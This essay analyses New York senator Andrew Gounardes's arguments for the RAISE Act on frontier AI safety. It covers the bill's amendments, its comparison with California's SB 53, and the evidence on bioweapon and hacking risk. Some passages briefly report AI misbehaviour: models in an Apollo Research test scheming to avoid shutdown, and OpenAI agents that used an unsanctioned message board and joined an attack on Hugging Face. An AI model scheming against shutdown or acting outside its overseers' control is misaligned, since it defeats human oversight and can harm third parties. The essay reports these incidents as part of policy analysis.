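# Andrew Gounardes's public case for regulating frontier AI developers

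## Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act and the public record

Andrew Gounardes is a Democratic New York state senator. He represents the 26th district, in Brooklyn, and chairs the Committee on Budget and Revenue, according to the New York State Senate's *Newsroom* page. He sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in the Senate. The state law requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow safety plans. Alex Bores, who represents part of Manhattan, sponsored the bill in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. Since the spring of 2025, Gounardes has argued for the law in press releases, an op-ed and remarks on the Senate floor. Broadly, he argues that the most advanced AI systems could help someone cause harm on a huge scale, that the companies building them have already promised to guard against this, and that the state should make that promise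 legally binding because Congress has not.

His earlier technology bills concerned children. He sponsored the New York Child Data Protection Act, whose companion, the SAFE for Kids Act, restricts addictive social media feeds. A photograph in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) shows him with Attorney General Letitia James in March 2024, pressing for limits on the algorithms and data tracking that technology companies aim at young people. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describes the SAFE for Kids Act as part of Governor Kathy Hochul's strategy for protecting children online.

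### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable and expensive AI models of its day. A law needs a more precise test, so every version of the RAISE Act sets a threshold for the computation used in training, the stage at which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) by running vast amounts of data through it. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which would take a computer doing a billion billion operations a second a little over three years.

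The law uses computation as a proxy for danger because a developer knows how much computation it has used, whereas nobody can know in advance how much harm a model could do. As a result, the law doesn't cover a model trained with less computation, however capable it is.

In June 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explained in its newsletter that the RAISE Act's thresholds put the legal burden on the handful of companies able to cause catastrophic harm. It also noted that the bill's threshold of $100 million in computing costs mirrored the one in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, also gave a commercial reason for limiting the rules to the biggest companies. They wrote in their May 2025 op-ed, *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, that this would leave smaller startups able to compete.

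### From the first bill to the amended law

Gounardes introduced the bill on March 27, 2025. *S 6953* (2025), from the legislative tracker Open States, shows that the Senate printed revised versions on June 3 and June 9. Both houses passed the June 9 version on June 12, with a Senate vote of 58 to 1. Its thirteen Senate sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo.

The legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until December 9. By then she had reportedly threatened either to veto it or to replace its whole text with California's new law, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. The compromise was a chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill as it stands and the legislature then passes a second bill with the agreed changes. So on December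 19, 2025, Hochul signed the June text unaltered. The changes came in S8828, which Gounardes introduced on January 8, 2026 and Hochul signed on March 27, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported.

Hochul referred to "certain clarifications" in her signing memo, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. That phrase understates the change, since the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repeals and replaces the entire article.

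The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after signing, which was March 19, 2026. The amendment postponing the effective date to January 1, 2027 became law eight days later, so the original act seems to have been in force, on paper, for about a week.

| | Bill as introduced, March 2025 | Text passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
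|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Same | Anyone training a model with over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as New York's amended law |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, from large developers | Yes, from large developers |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No | No |
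| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if death is imminent |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million per violation |
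| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

Every New York version lets the attorney general sue large developers for violations. The March bill also let employees ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order if they were harmed by a breach of its whistleblower section. The two later versions state that they create no private right to sue.

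As Gounardes introduced it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It also barred them from punishing employees, contractors or unpaid advisers for telling the attorney general about a serious danger, whether or not the company was breaking any law. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the June 9 print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). (The DWT alert lists a yearly audit among the act's requirements, but the text Hochul signed contains none.) The legislature also dropped a requirement that newcomers write a plan before training their first frontier model.

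Bores gave a reason for one of these cuts, the whistleblower section. MultiState quotes his view that New York's labor law already covers "most (if not all)" of the conduct in that section. If he is right, removing it made little difference. The audit had no such substitute, because nothing else in the bill required an outsider to check whether a company was following its own plan.

The ban lasted longer than that, and both the March bill and the June text forbade large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, caused through certain weapons or through crimes that a model commits largely on its own. The ban was still there when Hochul signed the act in December. S. 8828 later removed it, along with the attorney general's express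 power under the act to seek a court order against a developer. The act still requires a developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. Gounardes calls this document a safety plan. A company that writes a weak framework and follows it may well be in compliance.

The maximum fines for the biggest companies fell twice. The March bill set fines as a percentage of a developer's spending on computing. The June text replaced the percentages with fixed sums, which were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million in the March bill to $10 million in the June text and $1 million in the current law.

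A less visible amendment changed which incidents companies must report. Under the June text, they would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which includes theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring still counts without any injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

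Some changes made the bill stricter for the companies. The threshold for mass harm fell from a hundred people to more than fifty, and the definition of catastrophic risk now includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks they find in models they use internally. They must also register every two years and pay for the office that oversees them.

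### How close the law is to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, on September 29, 2025, between the New York legislature's vote and Hochul's signature. The amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found that New York copied the California text directly in many places, including most of the legislative findings and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. They call the core transparency requirements identical. Hochul did not publicly explain the shift, but they guess that the California model seemed less exposed to an industry backlash.

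New York has the advantage of a faster deadline, a higher fine for repeat violations, and a new office that can add reporting requirements by regulation. California has the whistleblower protection, which matters more there because, as MultiState points out, most of the major developers are in that state. New York also limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly within its borders, which could help defend it in court against the charge that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce.

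Developers covered by SB 53 already have to do most of what New York requires, so the practical gain from the second law lies largely in those differences. No developer has yet had to comply with the amended text. The new office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). By then Illinois also had a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

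On May 15, 2026, Gounardes introduced two bills to win back some of what he had given up. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would bring back a yearly check by an outside verifier, whose pay could not depend on the result and who would need state accreditation from 2029. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026) would have the state set minimum standards for companies' plans, closing the gap that lets companies set their own standards.

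At the end of October, he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright went much further, proposing a "RAISE Act 2.0". It would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. State-licensed examiners would review their safety practices, regulators could limit the computing power they use for training, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activity. BKReader reported proposed fines of up to $1 million a day, rising to $3 million a day for later violations. In early November, the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee.

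### What Gounardes has said, and in whose words

His main public statements on the law, and on the federal attempts to block laws like it, are these:

- May 2025, op-ed. Bores and Gounardes set out the case for the bill in the magazine City & State.
- May 12, 2025, joint release. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, answered a plan by Republicans in Congress.
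- June 12, 2025, floor remarks. Gounardes spoke for the bill on the day it passed. The official transcript of that day's sitting is the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025).
- June 12, 2025, release with a statement of his own. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared the bill to seatbelts and airbags.
- July 31, 2025, joint release. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sam Altman is Right*, took up a warning about biological threats from the head of OpenAI.
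- August 21, 2025, joint release. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, responded to companies signing the European Union's code of practice.
- September 29, 2025, joint release. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, welcomed SB 53.
- November 20, 2025, his own statement. Gounardes (2025), in *Trump’s Proposed Ban on State AI Safeguards*, reacted to reports of a coming executive order.
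- December 8, 2025, joint release. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Trump’s Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway*, replied to President Trump's announcement of the order.
- December 11, 2025, his own statement. Gounardes (2025), in *Trump’s Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk*, followed on the day of the order itself.
- December 19, 2025, release with separate quotations from each sponsor. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) describes the amended law that the sponsors had agreed with Hochul, although the text she signed that day was still the old one.
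- September 3, 2026, joint statement. Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, asked the AI companies to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. The other signers were Scott Wiener of California and two Illinois legislators.
- Late October 2026, his own statement. Introducing the RAISE Act 2.0, Gounardes said, in words that StateScoop quotes, "It's time to rein in the AI arms race."

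Some of these texts are better evidence than others of what Gounardes himself thinks. The floor remarks are the best evidence, because he delivered them in person and a stenographer took them down. The statements in his name alone come next. He is responsible for every word of them, but press staff commonly draft such quotations, and these show signs of shared drafting. His statement of June 12, 2025 ends by calling the act "a step into the future we all want and deserve", which is very nearly the last line of the op-ed he had signed with Bores a month earlier. Its line about companies having no incentive to cut corners or put profits over safety also appears, barely altered, in the background section that his office wrote beneath it. The statement of November 20, however, opens with "It's screwed up", which sounds like spoken language.

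Both sponsors endorse the argument in the joint releases and the op-ed. These documents don't show who wrote which sentence, so a phrase in them can't safely be attributed to Gounardes alone. The September 2026 statement has five signers, so it is even weaker evidence of his particular reasoning.

Staff wrote the background sections, but these contain most of the evidence. The background to the June 12 release cites scientific reports and the companies' own test results, while Gounardes mentions none of them in his quoted statement. Staff also wrote the headlines. His office put "Slow Down" in the headline of the September 2026 statement, though the five signers wrote only of "pacing".

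Some of the fullest explanations of the bill's design come from Bores alone. He wrote the memo that first summarized its requirements for AI companies, and as the guest on Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The RAISE Act*, he argues for third-party audits and whistleblower protections. His explanations are good evidence of what the sponsors wanted the bill to do, but only indirect evidence of how Gounardes would defend it.

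## The argument from catastrophic risk

Gounardes does not set out his main argument for the RAISE Act step by step, but in the op-ed, the floor remarks and the releases of June and July 2025 it runs roughly as follows:

1. The most advanced AI models could soon help cause mass harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. The people who know the technology best, including some who run AI companies, say so themselves.
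3. The technology is changing so quickly that little time remains to prepare.
4. So the law must require safeguards now, before the harm happens.

Gounardes relies heavily on experts, since a state senator can't test an AI model himself. In the New York State Senate's transcript, he tells his colleagues that the warning is "not just Andrew Gounardes saying that", and cites leading computer scientists and the heads of AI companies. To show that time was short, Bores and Gounardes predicted in the op-ed that models would "code themselves" within a few years, and noted that AI already wrote over a quarter of Google's new code. They also cited a deadline for regulation that the AI company Anthropic had proposed.

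None of these texts estimates the probability of a disaster. The argument doesn't depend on a high probability, because a small chance may be enough if hundreds of people could die and the cost of precautions falls on a few very rich companies. It does depend on the danger being real and fairly close, and on safety plans reducing that danger. Evidence about what AI models can do is irrelevant to whether safety plans would work.

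### Misuse, crime and loss of control

Most of the dangers Gounardes names involve a person using AI to hurt other people. The op-ed's warning begins "In the wrong hands", and in his own statement of June 12, 2025, Gounardes wanted safety plans so that companies' products "aren't used to hurt people". He gives biological weapons the most attention. They are in the headline of the July 2025 release, and on the Senate floor he named only biological and chemical weapons. Cyberattacks and financial crime usually appear in a list, without detail.

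Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The op-ed mentions it in one sentence, and Gounardes's office raised it in the background to the June release by quoting the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review by an international group of experts.

The law treats these dangers differently, because it covers ordinary crimes only if a model commits them largely on its own. A thief who uses a cloned voice to empty bank accounts is an example of AI in the wrong hands, but the law does not cover that thief or a hacker who directs a model step by step. Gounardes's usual phrase about AI in the wrong hands therefore describes the weapons part of the law well but the rest rather poorly.

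His wording also describes two different scales of disaster. In the op-ed, AI in the wrong hands poses "existential risks to humanity", a phrase that usually refers to extinction or something comparably final. A month later his office reused the sentence but changed "existential" to "catastrophic", which fits the evidence better. One of the op-ed's examples is severe financial harm to consumers and companies, which is not existential. The Safety Report discusses human extinction in connection with loss of control, whereas the op-ed applies "existential" to misuse. Supporting the law requires only the weaker claim, because the law's threshold for mass harm is far below the end of humanity.

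### Where the biological evidence comes from

Bores and Gounardes wrote in the op-ed that OpenAI's latest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. They took both points from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a safety-test report published with the two models in April 2025. The quotations are accurate, but the op-ed omits OpenAI's statement that the risk from helping experts was "limited" because such people already know a great deal. It also omits that both models fell short of the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

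The test results behind that judgment were mixed. The models beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. When OpenAI asked them to find and fix errors in laboratory protocols, none matched the 54% consensus score of 19 PhD scientists. The versions meant for release also refused every operational planning step in one of the biological tests. OpenAI still expected its models to reach the High level "in the near future", so the op-ed conveys the company's forecast fairly, but the tests had not yet shown a model giving novices that kind of help.

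Bores and Gounardes credited the Safety Report with identifying a model whose plans for biological weapons beat those of PhD experts 72% of the time. The report does contain that claim, nearly word for word, but the figure comes from a test in OpenAI's *o1 System Card*. OpenAI showed biology experts pairs of answers to long questions about laboratory work relevant to biological threats. One answer came from a model called o1-preview and the other from a human expert with internet access. The judges preferred the model's answer for accuracy 72.4% of the time, where 50% would have meant a tie. They also preferred it 69.5% of the time for ease of understanding and 74.3% of the time for ease of carrying out in a lab. The 44 judges made 5,575 comparisons across five versions of three models.

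So the judges were comparing answers to questions, not complete plans for a weapon. The winning version of o1-preview also lacked the safety training OpenAI gave the released version, which consistently refused to help with some stages of the process. The op-ed's other quotation, about details that experts "could not find online", is based on a separate exercise in which six biologists used the model for a week. Two of them said it was significantly helpful in providing information they wouldn't have found online.

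OpenAI concluded that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. But according to the Safety Report, OpenAI had not assessed how useful the models were to novices, which weakens that conclusion. The tests therefore leave open the most worrying question, which is whether the models could help novices create biological threats.

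The op-ed presents AI developers, leading scientists and international bodies as independent sources that agree, but its two main pieces of evidence on biological weapons both come from OpenAI's own tests, one of them cited through an international report. The July release added a third warning, from OpenAI's chief executive. The Safety Report drew on other studies as well, but Bores and Gounardes did not cite them.

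His office also made the Safety Report sound more certain than it is. The June background cites it as a warning that "near-future" systems may lead to AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. But the Safety Report says in its next sentence that experts disagree, with some thinking such risks are decades away and others expecting societal-scale harm within a few years. This weakens the claim that little time remains, which depends on the second group being right.

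### The shutdown experiment, the pause letter and Sam Altman

As evidence for the risk of losing control of AI, the op-ed cites an experiment by Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception. Apollo told models to pursue a goal at all costs and found that they would scheme to avoid being shut down. The experiment is evidence of what models can do under pressure, but it provides little evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

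The op-ed also cites a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, as a sign that calls for regulation were coming from inside the technology industry. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* mainly called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The RAISE Act does not include a pause. It is closest to the letter's request that labs and independent experts write shared safety protocols during the pause. The letter shows that many people were worried, but it provides no test or incident as further evidence for the case.

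Altman's remarks are more recent and more specific. On July 22, 2025, a questioner at a banking conference asked him what kept him up at night. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) contains his full answer. He first described a hypothetical in which an adversary of the United States gets superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone else and uses it to design a bioweapon or take down the power grid. He then said the biological and cybersecurity capabilities of existing models were "getting quite significant". He added that the world was not taking the warnings seriously and that he didn't know what else OpenAI could do. He was less worried about loss of control, but called it "a very grave concern if it came to pass".

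Nine days later, Gounardes and Bores repeated Altman's phrases correctly but turned "bio capability" into an ability to create biothreats. They also wrote, "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now." Altman's answer contained no call for regulation, though the sponsors could reasonably conclude from his warning that it was needed now.

### "Right now is fully capable of"

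Gounardes made his strongest claim on the Senate floor on June 12, 2025. He wanted governments to ensure that AI served the public good and not the creation of chemical and biological weapons, "which this technology right now is fully capable of". Moments earlier he had told the chamber that AI was developing beyond our ability to understand what it was "fully capable of", and the two statements can't both be entirely true.

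Taken literally, the claim went well beyond what developers were reporting. OpenAI's current models were below its High level. A week after the speech, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach that level. Heidecke also said that AI was "not yet" creating entirely new biological threats, and that he was more worried about people replicating known ones. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* likewise described what models could do in the wrong hands.

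On a more generous reading, Gounardes meant only that AI could give some help to a person making such a weapon. That was true for experts, at least for planning, and was becoming harder to rule out for novices. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not exclude that possibility. Less than six weeks after the speech, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* report described the model's High rating as precautionary, since the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Gounardes was therefore presenting as established fact something the developers treated as an open possibility.

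Later findings lend some support to his argument. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI can lower the expertise someone needs to develop biological and chemical weapons. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on some specialist knowledge in chemistry and biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found in 2026 that an unreleased model set a record on its virology test but did not beat the record on a test of very rare expert knowledge.

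Testers have also gone beyond question-and-answer exams. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* measured whether an OpenAI model could write code for a laboratory robot, design proteins and evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. These tasks are much closer to the practical steps of making a weapon. But they take place on a computer, so they can't show whether a novice could make one in a laboratory, and "fully capable" remains too strong.

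The change is clearer for cyberattacks. In the spring of 2025, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking puzzles when OpenAI gave it twelve attempts at each, but it could not complete a realistic network attack unless the testers supplied part of the solution. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Later that year, the AI Security Institute tested the first model able to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require over ten years of human experience. It also found that models' average success on apprentice-level tasks had risen to 50%, from just over 10% in early 2024. Gounardes has said far less about hacking than about bioweapons, but the evidence for his warnings has grown fastest on hacking.

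### Tests, company motives and present harms

Critics can fairly object that nearly all of this evidence comes from tests. The op-ed mentions real misuse, including surveillance in China and scams run from Cambodia, but nothing near the scale that the law targets. Waiting for a real attack is a strange standard for biological weapons, however, because researchers can't run the decisive experiment. The Safety Report explains that governments often prohibit such testing and keep key evidence secret. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early precautions may turn out to be useless, while late ones may come after the damage. This dilemma is a good reason for light precautions but a weaker one for burdensome precautions, so it supports the original RAISE Act, which mostly demands plans and reports, better than it supports the limits on computing power in the RAISE Act 2.0.

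In January 2025, loss of control looked like the most speculative of the dangers, when the Safety Report's experts found broad agreement that existing AI could not pose it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the evaluator METR, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter to Senate leaders and called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential". The letter used the word that Gounardes's office had dropped in June 2025 and applied it to loss of control, the danger he had discussed least.

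Another worry is that a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising how powerful the product is. The Guardian's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear* (2025) described Altman's conference appearance in roughly these terms, as both a warning and a sales pitch for OpenAI's importance.

The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI also has a motive to understate danger, because a High rating triggers extra safeguards under its own rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed a political group that campaigned against Bores and opposed state regulation of AI, according to TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025). That would be an odd choice if the warnings were meant to bring in state laws that suited OpenAI, although a company can enjoy the publicity and still fight the law. Axios (2026) reported that by September 2026 Altman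 expected companies like OpenAI to have to slow their releases until their controls caught up, although the break-in had by then put him under pressure to sound careful. Independent testing is a better answer to the suspicion than any guess about motives, and Gounardes can now cite much more of it than he did in 2025.

The remaining objection is that extreme risks draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The Safety Report lists scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms, and the RAISE Act does little about any of them. At the same conference, Altman also said that AI had defeated most ways of proving one's identity other than passwords, and that he feared an "impending fraud crisis". The sponsors used his remark about biology in their release but left out the one about fraud.

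Bores and Gounardes accepted this limit, writing that the bill "doesn't attempt to be a catch-all". One law need not cover everything, but a legislator's time is finite, and Gounardes has followed this law with an amendment and three more bills on frontier AI. It is hard to know whether that work displaced other work. His earlier laws on children's online safety weaken the charge that he neglects everyday harms.

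## Safety plans as common sense, and the companies' own promises

Gounardes gives two arguments that safety plans are the right response to the dangers he sees in frontier models. The first is that anybody who makes a dangerous product should have a plan for keeping it safe. The second is that the leading AI companies have already promised to write such plans, so a law requiring them is practical, and it is needed because competition will otherwise weaken those promises.

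### The seatbelt comparison

In his statement of June 12, 2025, Gounardes asked why parents who wouldn't let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags would let the child "use an incredibly powerful AI without basic safeguards". He said people would expect a safety plan from "any company working on a potentially dangerous product".

The comparison with carmakers explains well why the state might intervene at all. A carmaker knows far more about its car than the buyer does, just as an AI developer knows far more about its product than the public does. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, added that makers of cars, drugs and airplanes routinely assess risks even though they can't foresee every one.

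The seatbelt comparison is a worse description of the act. A seatbelt is a particular device, engineers agree on how to test it, and regulators set a standard it must meet. Frontier models have no agreed equivalent. Frazier (2025), a law and AI specialist at the University of Texas, noted in the Lawfare critique *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* that researchers and the labs had proposed many protections but that "no consensus has emerged". The act therefore leaves the choice to each developer. A similar car law would require each manufacturer to publish a description of the restraints it had chosen and then install them, and a manufacturer could comply with a flimsy strap.

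The mention of a child in the comparison is also misleading. Gounardes told his colleagues on the Senate floor that same day that he was "not talking about your chatbots", according to the New York State Senate's transcript. That was accurate, since the bill deals with mass harm and does almost nothing for a child using a chatbot. His earlier laws on children's online safety are much closer to seatbelts in this sense.

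Encode defends the flexible approach by arguing that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to keep engineering specifications out of a statute, but a government can require tests without specifying the engineering. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs. He concludes that qualified outsiders should test frontier models and that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. He thinks disclosure was the right policy in 2025, when nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, but that it is no longer enough. Gounardes's comparison supports his own RAISE Act 2.0, or something like Amodei's proposal, better than it supports the law he passed.

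In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores cites two closer precedents, New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial institutions and its 2019 SHIELD Act, which covers any business that handles New Yorkers' data. Both require companies to run a security program, document it and report breaches. The attorney general has won cases against companies that didn't comply, and Wall Street firms did not move to Delaware. Bores gives no figures on whether breaches became rarer, so his example is good evidence that the state can enforce such a law but weaker evidence that the law prevents harm.

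### Promises and the pressure to break them

In their May 2025 op-ed, Bores and Gounardes wrote that the act "codifies what some responsible AI companies have already promised to do". They argued that making these promises law would remove the economic incentive to cut corners, which they said some companies were "already starting to do".

Bores explained in his own article how competition shortens safety testing. In his example, Company A spends six months on testing, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. Next time A also spends three months, and the testing time keeps shrinking, although neither company wants to release a dangerous model.

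The op-ed did not name the companies cutting corners, but several developers could fit that description. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and in May xAI missed its own deadline for finishing its safety framework. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Amodei had told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's commitments had, "fingers crossed", held up pretty well, but in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't show beforehand that its safety measures were adequate.

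The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are the best evidence for the argument, because both companies cited their competitors' behavior as a reason. Missed deadlines are weaker evidence, because competition may not have caused them.

Amodei also described competition encouraging safety. He said that within months of Anthropic publishing its safety policy, the other companies had done the same. Good practices can therefore spread without a law, but copying a promise is easier than keeping it when that would delay a product.

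The bigger difficulty is that the act sets no minimum for testing. Company A and Company B could both write three months into their plans, or two weeks, and the race to the bottom would continue in public. The act would stop B from promising six months and quietly doing three, which has some value. But the op-ed's claim that the law would ensure "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners" is much too strong. The race is a better argument for S. 10456, Gounardes's later bill to have the state set minimum standards for plans.

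The more faithfully companies keep their promises, the less the sponsors can add with a law that repeats them. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* made a version of this objection in December 2025, calling a New York copy of California's law "largely redundant". One of its sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". The best reply is that a company can withdraw a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. The act requires the company to keep some plan in force, and lets a second attorney general sue if the company doesn't follow its plan.

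### The European code

On August 21, 2025, Gounardes and Bores cited the news that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and "dozens" of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. Opponents had said that rules like the RAISE Act were bad for business or impossible to follow. The sponsors wrote that the signatures made clear this "was always a lie".

The European Commission's list of signatories then had about two dozen names. It included Google and Anthropic, but also many small firms, so the sponsors' phrase "dozens of major developers" was an exaggeration. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one most like the RAISE Act. xAI's partial signature therefore helps the sponsors' case more than it hurts it.

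The signatures are fair evidence that large developers thought they could tolerate such duties, but not that the duties make models safer, because the companies had barely begun to carry them out. Signing was also less voluntary than the release suggested. The code is a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. If anything, this makes the European example more relevant to New York, since the companies accepted duties that were backed by law.

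"Lie" was unfair, though, because an opponent could honestly believe that a rule was workable but bad for business. The opponents were also often not the companies that signed. In a letter published in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, trade associations and policy groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, warned that the bill could undermine New York's position in technology.

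### What Amodei asked for

Gounardes also cited Amodei, who published an op-ed in the New York Times on June 5, 2025. A week later, Gounardes told the Senate that Amodei had asked the government to require a safety plan, put guardrails in place, and "help us have a pull-the-plug contingency plan". He added, "And that's what we're doing with the RAISE Act today."

Amodei was mainly arguing against a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which he called "too blunt", according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). He wanted the White House and Congress to agree on a federal transparency standard. In his 2026 essay, he says Anthropic's position at the time was that developers should be required to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. That is close to a safety plan,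 so this part of Gounardes's account was fair.

But he left out that Amodei wanted a federal standard, which matters because the speech was for a state bill. The "pull-the-plug" plan is harder to trace, since neither Reuters nor CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency, argues against Trump bill’s decade-long state regulatory freeze* mentions one. The closest provision in the final law requires a company to describe how it identifies and responds to safety incidents, but the response needn't include a way to shut a model down.

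Anthropic had not endorsed the bill either. Jack Clark, one of its founders, complained that month that it was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. Gounardes told TechCrunch that this criticism was mistaken, because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. Anthropic later supported the bill, and Amodei now lists the RAISE Act among the laws the company helped to pass.

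Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got the rules he wanted. The RAISE Act's exemption for smaller companies addresses most of this concern, but a challenger that outgrows the exemption takes on duties that established companies already have staff to handle.

### Frazier's objections and Salib's reply

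Frazier doubted that the act would achieve its own aims. A $10 million fine might be a routine expense for the largest labs but threaten the survival of smaller ones. The attorney general's office, short of money and technical staff, might prefer to sue smaller labs because they have fewer lawyers. Judges with little training in AI would have to decide which "reasonable protections" would "appropriately reduce" the risk, and later courts might feel bound by their early mistakes. Companies would protect themselves with ever longer reports, which Frazier called "accountability theatre". Frazier also thought there were too few qualified auditors to do the yearly checks.

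Two weeks later Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who is sceptical of most AI regulation, responded in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (2025). He said these criticisms weren't exactly wrong, but most of them would count against any law, because every law has some vague terms and every regulator lacks resources. He thought vagueness could even help when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because each company can pick the ones that least hinder its work. He also argued that rejecting an imperfect law makes sense only if a better one is likely to follow, which he doubted.

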